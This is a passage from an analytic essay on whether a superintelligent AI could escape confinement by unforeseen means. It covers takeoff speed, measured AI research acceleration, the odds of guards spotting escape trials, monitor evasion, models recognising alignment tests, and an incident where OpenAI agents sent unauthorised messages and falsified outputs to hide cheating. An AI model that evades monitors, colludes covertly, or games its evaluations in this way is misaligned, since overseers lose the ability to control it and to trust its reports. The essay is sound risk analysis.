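All these successes came in tasks where a test could distinguish good answers from bad ones, such as the result of a game, a proof checker or a matching seed. A learning system needs such a signal to improve, and people need one to know that it has succeeded. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which is a large but limited category. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) finds it reassuring that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Most of the evidence here fits that description, though the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 are an exception.

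Whether a method gets through a barrier can often be tested conclusively. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers often study AES with some of the rounds removed.

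The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model worked mostly on its own, that each result cost about $100,000, and that the attack on HAWK took 60 hours and halved the strength of its keys. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits is a severe loss. The attack on a weakened version of AES was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, a loss of only about eight to ten bits. Neither attack affects any system in use.

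These results come closer to premise 3 than Move 37 does, because experts had spent years looking for weaknesses in these two algorithms and had missed some, whereas nobody had been trying to guard against a fifth-line move in Go. The attacks seem to be new uses of known mathematics, and experts could easily recognise them by checking whether they recover what they should in the stated number of steps. Beforehand, the reviewers had only a list of the attacks they had tried, and no comparable test to show that they had found every attack.

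## Self-improvement and whether people would notice in time

An AI system that improves itself keeps changing, so anything people learn about it describes an earlier version. The cryptographers who reviewed HAWK and AES didn't have this problem, because neither algorithm changed while they studied it.

Self-improvement affects premises 2 to 4. People who can't predict a system's actions from its design can still learn its habits by watching it, but a more capable version may behave differently (premise 2). The system also gains new options (premise 3). Even if engineers somehow listed every option on Monday, by Friday the system could have learned enough chemistry or programming to carry out plans that were previously beyond it. And people have less time to notice a new ability before the system uses it (premise 4).

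The modest conclusion doesn't depend on self-improvement, because a system that never changed could still have options outside list K. Self-improvement matters more for the strong conclusion, which requires people to notice too late. Whether they do depends a great deal on how fast the system improves.

### Fast and slow takeoff

People who write about superintelligence call the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it a *takeoff*. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of about 3% a year, output takes more than 20 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff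 would bring the fastest growth in history. So two people who both say they expect a slow takeoff may disagree by decades about how long it will last.

A safety committee that meets once a month could miss a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasted decades, engineers could study each version before building the next, so some critics expect gradual progress to let people correct their mistakes.

Self-improvement can be fast or slow. Suppose a system's first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the rate at which the system does research. If every doubling requires the same amount of research, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of doublings would fit into two years. No real system could do this, because something else, such as the supply of chips, would run short. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before,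 every doubling takes 12 months. If each requires three times as much, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress slows even though the system keeps improving itself.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore avoid the loose term and ask when a "self-sustaining acceleration" would occur. By this they mean that AI systems can make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They complain that people often confuse this with the full automation of AI research. In the example where each doubling needs three times as much research, machines could do all of the work and progress would still not accelerate.

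### Out-innovating the rest of the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that economic growth might then become much faster. He doubted that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from weaker than its rivals to overpowering all of them within weeks. He thought most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people, who copy, buy and sell one another's ideas.

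Hanson returned to the point in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 response to Bostrom's book. Everyone else is also trying to innovate, so a small project that pulled far ahead would have to become better at it than the rest of the world put together. He asked what could give it such a large advantage. If the project starts with 1% of the world's research capacity, it must get 99 times as much out of each unit of that capacity as everyone else to match their combined output.

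Yudkowsky answered that human innovators have improved their tools and institutions but have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI system could improve the part of itself that makes improvements, so he thought the record of human economies was a poor guide. He also pointed to human evolution as evidence that a modest change in the design of a mind can bring a huge change in what it can do. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have a broadly similar design, but only humans have been able to travel to the Moon.

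Hanson put more weight on culture, which lets each generation start with the discoveries of earlier ones. If culture explains most of our lead over chimpanzees, the example supports Hanson, because that lead came from many minds sharing ideas. Both explanations are probably partly right, since chimpanzees lack the brains to take part in human culture, and a single person without culture would not get to the Moon.

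Yudkowsky also replied that a project can read everything the rest of the world publishes while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it doesn't have to out-innovate the world from scratch. He doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily trade improvements. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero's self-taught mastery of Go. Hanson replied that this was one narrow task, and that a broadly capable system would need a great many such abilities.

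Recent events give each of them some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares companies using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. OpenAI took the lead when its rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic caught up when its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. No company has yet pulled away from the others for good, much as Hanson would expect. But the companies keep secrets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was trying to protect information that could speed up other developers.

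Hanson's objection is strongest against the scenario in which a machine conquers the world. A confined system trying to get one message out of a building would have to outwit only the guards. It could do that even if it were far less inventive than humanity as a whole, but it would still have to deal with the rest of the world afterward.

### How fast one measure has been falling

Measurements from the autumn of 2026 can replace some of this speculation with numbers. The first is of *pretraining loss*. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor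 would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models typically gave to the correct next piece of code grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

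Self-improvement may have had little to do with the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research piled up unused and then took effect within months. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year on average, about a third of the recent rate. If gw is right, the rapid fall should soon slow down, but there is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell whether it will.

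There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks it probably isn't, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

Even a perfectly measured loss would not measure general intelligence. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes a model before the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write programs, among other things. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 illustrate how much this stage can matter. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they had roughly the same pretraining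 loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, describes a METR research note on why two broader indices of ability show no break matching the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer.

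Another limitation, which matters more for premise 3, is that someone could know exactly what next year's loss would be and still not know what next year's model could do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

The second measurement, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tested how well AI models choose experiments, a skill that self-improvement would need. The researchers wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a small language model. The model proposed an experiment, a separate AI system (the same one in every run) wrote the code and ran it, and the model read the results and proposed another. It could use 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each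 problem, who worked with the same coding system and limits. The best human attempt was the standard.

The efficiency multiplier compares a model with the best expert. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

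An ability that doubles every three months grows fourfold between reviews held six months apart. Its average level over that period is about 2.2 times what reviewers last measured. When the ability doubled every 14 months, it grew by only about 35% in half a year. To keep the growth between reviews that small now, reviewers would have to meet about every 39 days.

The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so growth over six months could be anywhere from about 2.3-fold to about 12-fold.

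The choice of score also matters. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results too, regardless of how much computing each attempt used. On that measure, models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. The two findings are compatible. If each doubling of computing time adds the same small amount to a result, a model that is ahead by that amount needs only half the time to reach any given result. Reviewers checking every six months would therefore find the models four times as good at reaching the expert's result quickly, but only about a third better in their final results.

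TasteVal tests one part of research rather than general intelligence. Its problems are small, experiments soon receive a clear score, and the model doesn't choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best people first measured how much results varied from run to run and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

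The models succeeded mostly by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none had a major component that was absent from the published literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained no such component either. The experts' submissions also contained none, so the test may give little reason to invent anything. The results may therefore be only weak evidence that a machine could not find means of the third grade, which rest on facts nobody knows.

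Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models of takeoff, and describe the outcome as naive extrapolation. In the first model, the chance that getting better at choosing research would be enough to cause an accelerating takeoff rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 17%. They had estimated a rise of only about 9%, but had left out the choice of experiments. Including it takes progress over the threshold for most of the values they consider plausible, provided that AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the result holds for only the upper half of those values, and it fails altogether once experiments take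 more than about 30% of spending.

It is harder to establish whether AI is already causing the acceleration. nostalgebraist asks why people attribute Anthropic's speed-up in 2025 to AI programmers when nobody explained OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 that way. Perhaps both companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later. There is more direct evidence that AI saves researchers time. METR's *Notes* summarise Thomas Kwa's calculation that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive. He based it on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's statement that its contributors now complete eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and still found that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

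### Why a smooth trend can hide a new ability

A system's options don't necessarily grow in proportion to its efficiency. A fourfold gain may add hardly any new options, or it may take the system past a threshold where many become available.

If a system gets each step of a plan right 90% of the time, it will complete a 50-step plan in which every step must succeed about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), and a reviewer who watches 20 attempts will probably see 20 failures. If its error rate then halves every three months, after six months it will get each step right 97.5% of the time and complete the plan about 28% of the time. The error rate fell smoothly, but to a reviewer who counted only completed plans, the ability would seem to appear suddenly. A reviewer who had recorded the errors on single steps could have predicted it, but only if they knew which plan to test.

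One remedy is to hold a review when the system reaches a certain level instead of on a certain date. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and wouldn't cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Faster progress would then bring the next review forward. But a limit based on loss alone would have required no review between GPT-4o and o3. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies would respond to such a limit by getting more out of reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods.

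Reviewers also need tests that still work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

### The chance of being seen

Premise 4 is that a system could find and use new means before people noticed. To see what this requires, suppose a system is trying to find a way past a barrier, and each trial has an independent 1% chance of being seen. The chance that nobody has seen anything after *n* trials is 0.99^*n*, which is 37% after 100 trials and under 1% after 500.

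On these assumptions, long searches are very risky for the system. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm needed about 250,000 tests to produce its tone discriminator. If someone watching for those tests had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of spotting each one, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 70 billion. But a more intelligent system could rule out most ideas by reasoning and run far fewer tests. If it needed only ten, each with a 1% chance of being noticed, it would have about a 90% chance of going unnoticed. This is probably the best reason to think that greater intelligence makes premise 4 more likely, though a method that depends on the details of particular equipment may still take many physical tests.

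The result is very different if the trials are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the guards are watching the route the system is using. If they are, they have a 2% chance of seeing each trial, and if they aren't, they can't see any. The average chance per trial is still 1%, but the chance that 500 trials go unseen rises from under 1% to about 50%. More trials hardly help the guards, because they will miss every trial if they are watching the wrong route. This is likely to be the situation with an unforeseen route, since people rarely monitor a route they haven't thought of. If no one is watching, the chance of remaining unseen is 100% however long the search lasts.

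A system that learns to hide also makes the trials dependent. If the first trial has a 1% chance of being noticed and each later trial has 99% of the chance of the one before (0.99%, then 0.9801%, and so on), there is about a 37% chance that nobody ever notices anything, even if the trials go on forever.

METR's *Notes* describe two relevant studies. In October 2025, Vincent Cheng, Thomas Kwa and Neev Parikh found that small models could learn to evade larger models monitoring them for a hidden second task. Harder hidden tasks were easier to detect, which is more encouraging because a dangerous plan is likely to be hard. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their alignment (whether they behave as people intend) from tests of their capability, often because the setting looks fake. If a system behaves well whenever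 it recognises a test, passing 500 tests may provide little more evidence of its alignment than passing one.

Dependence can also help the guards, because one suspicious event may lead them to search all the old records and find hundreds of trials they had missed. They can also watch for results, such as data leaving the building, without having to guess the route.

But someone who sees a trial must also recognise it and respond in time. A monitor that raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms a day if the system takes a million such actions daily. People will learn to ignore most of those alarms and may ignore a real one too. And if the system makes all 500 trials on Monday afternoon, the log will almost certainly contain evidence of them, but that won't help the guards much if they don't read it until Friday.

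### About 1,200 agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged unauthorised messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they investigated.

The episode supports the weak form of premise 3, because an arrangement meant to keep the agents apart failed. It provides little evidence for or against the stronger forms, because the agents were not superintelligent and acted partly on a mistaken belief about how their evaluation would be scored. Their means were also of the first grade, an overlooked case of a known kind, since engineers know that programs with access to the same place may be able to leave messages there.

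The incident is also some evidence for premise 4. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, so a team that checked once a day could have found a large group where there had been none the day before. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, which suggests that the company was still working out what the agents had been doing weeks later. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

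None of this shows when anyone at OpenAI first noticed. If nobody did before July, the model of independent trials doesn't fit this case. If the company had a separate 1% chance of spotting each of 1,200 agents, the probability of missing them all would be about six in a million. It is much more likely that nobody was looking in the right place.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, which included the agents' written reasoning. From these they could reconstruct who started the exchange, how it spread and why the agents said they took part. Some agents had tried to hide evidence of cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts contained output that an agent had deliberately falsified, but the falsifications the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot. They found no case in which an agent had managed to alter the original record.

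That is good evidence that people can understand such an episode afterwards, at least when the agents' abilities are like these, but weaker evidence about a more capable system. If agents succeeded in altering the record of their actions, the change would be hard to find by reading that record, and these agents had already thought of trying to alter it. Engineers could guard against this by sending a copy of every action to a separate machine that the agents can't write to, but this would work only if the engineers were right about what the agents can reach.

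## Limits that more intelligence does not remove

Some tasks may stay beyond a system however much it improves itself. Critics object that people who fear superintelligence write as if intelligence had no limit and "it would think of something" answered every difficulty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) connects this confidence with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew where everything was and what forces acted on it. The paper accepts that a superintelligence would far outdo people at many tasks, but argues that there are some tasks nobody can do well.

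AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from the same investigation, compares three games. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while chess left plenty of room to play better than the best humans. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit on performance can exist without people being close to it. Premise 3 depends on which of the three games is most like getting a message out of a guarded building.

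### How small errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. Unlike a real pinball board, his is flat and frictionless, and the disks don't kick the ball. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

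Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths 1 mm apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, at least 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) apart. Bouncing doubles this difference, as tilting a mirror turns the reflected beam through twice the angle. The balls leave at least 0.1 radians apart, and after crossing the 5 cm gap they are at least 5 mm apart. In general, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*, where *L* is the gap and *R* is the radius. With a 5 cm gap and a 2 cm radius, this factor is 5.

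Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game for more than 12 bounces.

The limit of 12 bounces is less firm than he suggests. He argues that nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more precise position means a less precise velocity. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle would allow an error roughly ten million times smaller than an atom's width. But the correction hardly helps the player, because ten million times the precision adds only about ten bounces.

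According to Heninger and Johnson, computer weather forecasts for the next few days have steadily improved, but forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on the place's past weather. A superintelligence could extend that limit by designing better instruments, though each extra day would require measurements several times as precise as those needed for the day before.

### Steering instead of predicting

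AI Impacts describes a kind of plan that chaos rules out. A confined system says something to a technician, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off a series of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories able to kill everyone. To choose the right words, the system would have to foresee how a change of tone would affect one conversation after another, and growing errors would make the forecast useless long before the end. AI Impacts admits that few people's worries about AI depend on plans like this.

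Heninger concludes more broadly that an agent who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well. In the LessWrong comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this doesn't follow, and that Heninger's own essay contains the counterexample. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board. Gwern says they can play for days without losing a ball. Fast reactions can also make up for poor foresight. The plasma in a fusion reactor would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place by constantly correcting it.

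Gwern is right about this, and being able to retry failed steps can make a large difference. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has an 80% chance of working. If the agent must commit to every step at the start, the whole plan works about 1% of the time. If it can see when a step has failed and try that step up to three times, each step works 99.2% of the time and the whole plan about 85%.

But to make corrections, the agent has to see what is happening and be able to act again. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote that an agent that loses its connection to a chaotic system also loses control of it. AI Impacts similarly says that controlling the weather would take new adjustments every day. A system that can get only one message out of a sealed room, and hears nothing back, is like Heninger's player launching the pinball, without a professional's ability to correct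 its path with the flippers.

Chaos rules out the story about the tone of voice, but such a system could still choose a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable details. A person who posts a letter can't predict the traffic, but the letter usually arrives because the driver deals with the traffic. Similarly, if the message persuaded someone outside to help, that person could respond to problems as they came up.

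Guards can also use unpredictability. Another commenter observed that agents who base their decisions on good random numbers are very hard to manipulate from a distance. If guards roll dice to decide which logs to read each hour, a system can't predict which logs they will skip, however intelligent it is. This doesn't help if the system acts in a way that none of the logs record.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts says prediction errors typically become important in less than a second. If that is true of the brain as a whole, even the best possible copy of a guard's brain would soon stop matching the original, so a superintelligence could not test thousands of messages on the copy to find one that would work on the guard.

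The difficulty of predicting what individuals will do is less reassuring than it sounds. AI Impacts concedes that much human behaviour is predictable, and that it has not compared its claim with the record of what human manipulators achieve. Confidence tricksters deceive people without modelling their neurons. A manipulator may not need to predict what any one person will do. If 1% of people would follow an instruction, there is a 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 300 will follow it. Unpredictability therefore gives a large organisation less protection than it gives a person who is a system's only guard.

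### Problems that take too long to solve

An agent may know all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out their consequences in time. For example, there are about 6 × 10^16 different round trips through 20 towns. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about two years to find the shortest. In that time, a computer a million times faster could handle only 24 towns, because every extra town multiplies the number of routes by at least 20.

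There are much better methods than checking every route. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind, and there may not be one. That depends on the answer to the *P versus NP* question, which *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. For instance, it is easy to check that a proposed route is shorter than 500 km, but it may be hard to find such a route.

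"Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With 100 items, a method that takes *n*^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^*n* needs about 10^30. Most researchers believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not easy to find. The question was posed in 1971, and Maier reports that nobody had proved this as of 25 November 2026.

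Even if they are right, an agent rarely needs the exact answer. A delivery company doesn't care much whether its route is the shortest or 2% longer. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though nobody has worked out perfect play in chess. Likewise, a system looking for a way past a barrier can use any way that works without proving it is the best one.

A superintelligence can't break a cipher with a 128-bit key if there is no better method than guessing. A key that is almost right is normally useless, so it would have to find the exact one among about 3 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all at a billion billion a second would take around ten trillion years.

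Nobody has proved that there is no better method. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), reprinted from the news site Axios, explains that much of modern encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being extremely hard. It also reports that in the week Maier was writing, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about a mathematical problem related to P versus NP. A proof that P and NP differ would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, but a particular cipher could still be weak, as the attack on HAWK showed. According to headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Anthropic has since announced that Claude found a new approach to problems behind quantum-resistant cryptography.

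Computational limits apply only to the problem as stated. For example, a thief who can't break a cipher may still be able to get the key from the person who keeps it. Gwern warns against arguing that because some problems are too hard to solve, AI can't be dangerous.

### How much a mind could infer from little data

Some facts can't be calculated from what people already know, so someone has to observe or experiment to learn them. People disagree about how often a very capable mind would need to do this.

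Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that these limits would not often hold back a superintelligence. In a world where people as clever as Einstein are common, stars begin to brighten and dim, sending one bit a second. Over a month and a half, about 4.2 million bits arrive and form a kind of picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the five-dimensional world the pictures show. Eventually humanity understands the senders' psychology, persuades them to provide internet access and gets their laboratories to build machines for it. For the senders, who think far more slowly, this takes three days.

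Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the favourite.

He accepts the theoretical limit that one new bit can, on average, rule out no more than half of what the observer still thinks possible. Even within that limit, 20 bits could be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame may contain millions of bits. But he also accepts that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it is completely uncorrelated with.

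In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that webcam frames of falling apples contain almost nothing about what causes gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each of them several billion times harder. In ten seconds of perfectly still air, the attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre, which no webcam could detect. The first few frames show that apples accelerate downwards at a constant rate, and later frames mostly repeat this.

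A video of two apples falling side by side looks like evidence against Newton, since they don't seem to move towards each other. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the observer must suppose that something out of view is about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a ball weighing about 160 kg and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal reveals that the article's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no law of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

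titotal and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky says only that it would consider the theory. He may be right about that, because the accelerating spaceship that titotal offers as a rival explanation is close to the lift thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity. But a hypothesis is not much use to an agent that has to act on it unless the agent can tell it apart from the alternatives, and titotal has the better argument about whether the superintelligence could do that.

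Einstein's own case is awkward for both of them. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, and instead made an imaginative leap to new axioms. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a great mind can go far on little evidence. But the evidence was little only compared with the scope of the theory. Einstein could draw on centuries of astronomy, and other physicists had reason to believe him after astronomers photographed starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse.

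### Attempts to test it

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by training language models only on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on writing from before 1900 and described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without understanding it.

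We can infer little about a superintelligence from this. The pre-1900 model is tiny by current standards, with about 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of such a model. 张 describes another model that was meant to contain no knowledge of anything after 1930 but sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

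Testing a modern model on famous discoveries is difficult because its training data includes accounts of them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time when the theories' names and terms were visible, and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. It always got relativity right, even in disguise, because the formula was recognisable under any names.

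张 also describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. The evidence was good enough, since Newton had found the right law with data from a single solar system. The model fell short at inference, which greater intelligence would improve, so its failure doesn't show how much a more intelligent system could infer from the same evidence.

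### What experiments cost

Even titotal expects an AI to discover laws of nature far faster than people did if it has the same observations. But on this view the AI would still need the observations, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to make them. A commenter on Heninger's pinball essay mentions that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. If the whole process takes 365 days, a machine that did the design instantly would still need 363. A reckless agent might skip the precautions that take up much of that time, but it could not make cells grow or patients fall ill any sooner.

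Another commenter concluded that people can control AI by controlling its access to data and equipment, much as they can control a fire through its fuel without understanding how it burns. He compared the situation to a game of Go in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. With enough of them, he argued, an average player would beat even an infinitely intelligent opponent. Someone replied that people who don't share the worry are "actively trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can". Both points seem correct. Limited access would handicap an AI, but people have to impose that limit, and companies have commercial reasons to connect their systems to laboratories, factories and customers.

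### Which unforeseen means the limits affect

The need for evidence limits means of the third grade most. To send messages by an undiscovered effect, a system would probably need experiments to discover the effect, and then more trials, like those of Layzell's circuits, to make it work in a particular room.

Only some new uses of known facts require physical trials. A system would still have to test a physical channel like the evolved radio on site, but it could develop and test an attack on a cipher entirely on a computer.

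These limits hardly constrain overlooked methods that use familiar means. Gwern lists ways to get a high score at pinball without playing well, such as opening the back of the machine with a credit card and switching it to the operator's settings, moving the ball with magnets, paying a professional to play, or gluing a false number over the display. None of these requires a new law of physics, the solution to a hard mathematical problem, or a forecast of the ball's thirteenth bounce. A plan made of familiar steps would still fail if it depended on a long chain of events going exactly as predicted, but most of these cheats take only one or two steps.

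The British research agency ARIA (2026) saw something similar when it tested whether AI agents could discover the hidden rules of a simulated world by experiment. In early runs, some agents could see logs or folders left over from previous attempts, and they sometimes tried to look up what earlier agents had done instead of doing the experiments.

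## Estimating a risk whose routes cannot be listed

Physics and computing rule out some unforeseen means, but they don't show how likely it is that one of the others would work. The strong conclusion depends on that probability, though the modest one does not. An engineer also needs it to decide how much to spend on guarding against something she can't describe.

### Leaving room for everything else

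In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a *prior* probability. She then raises or lowers that probability according to how strongly the hypothesis predicted what she observes. If the list may be incomplete, she can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested this in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind.

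*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen (0.01^5) and about one in 3,000 for a careless one (0.2^5). If the inspector initially thought the two equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But five positives would be strange even for a careless kitchen, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, a possibility she had not included in her calculation.

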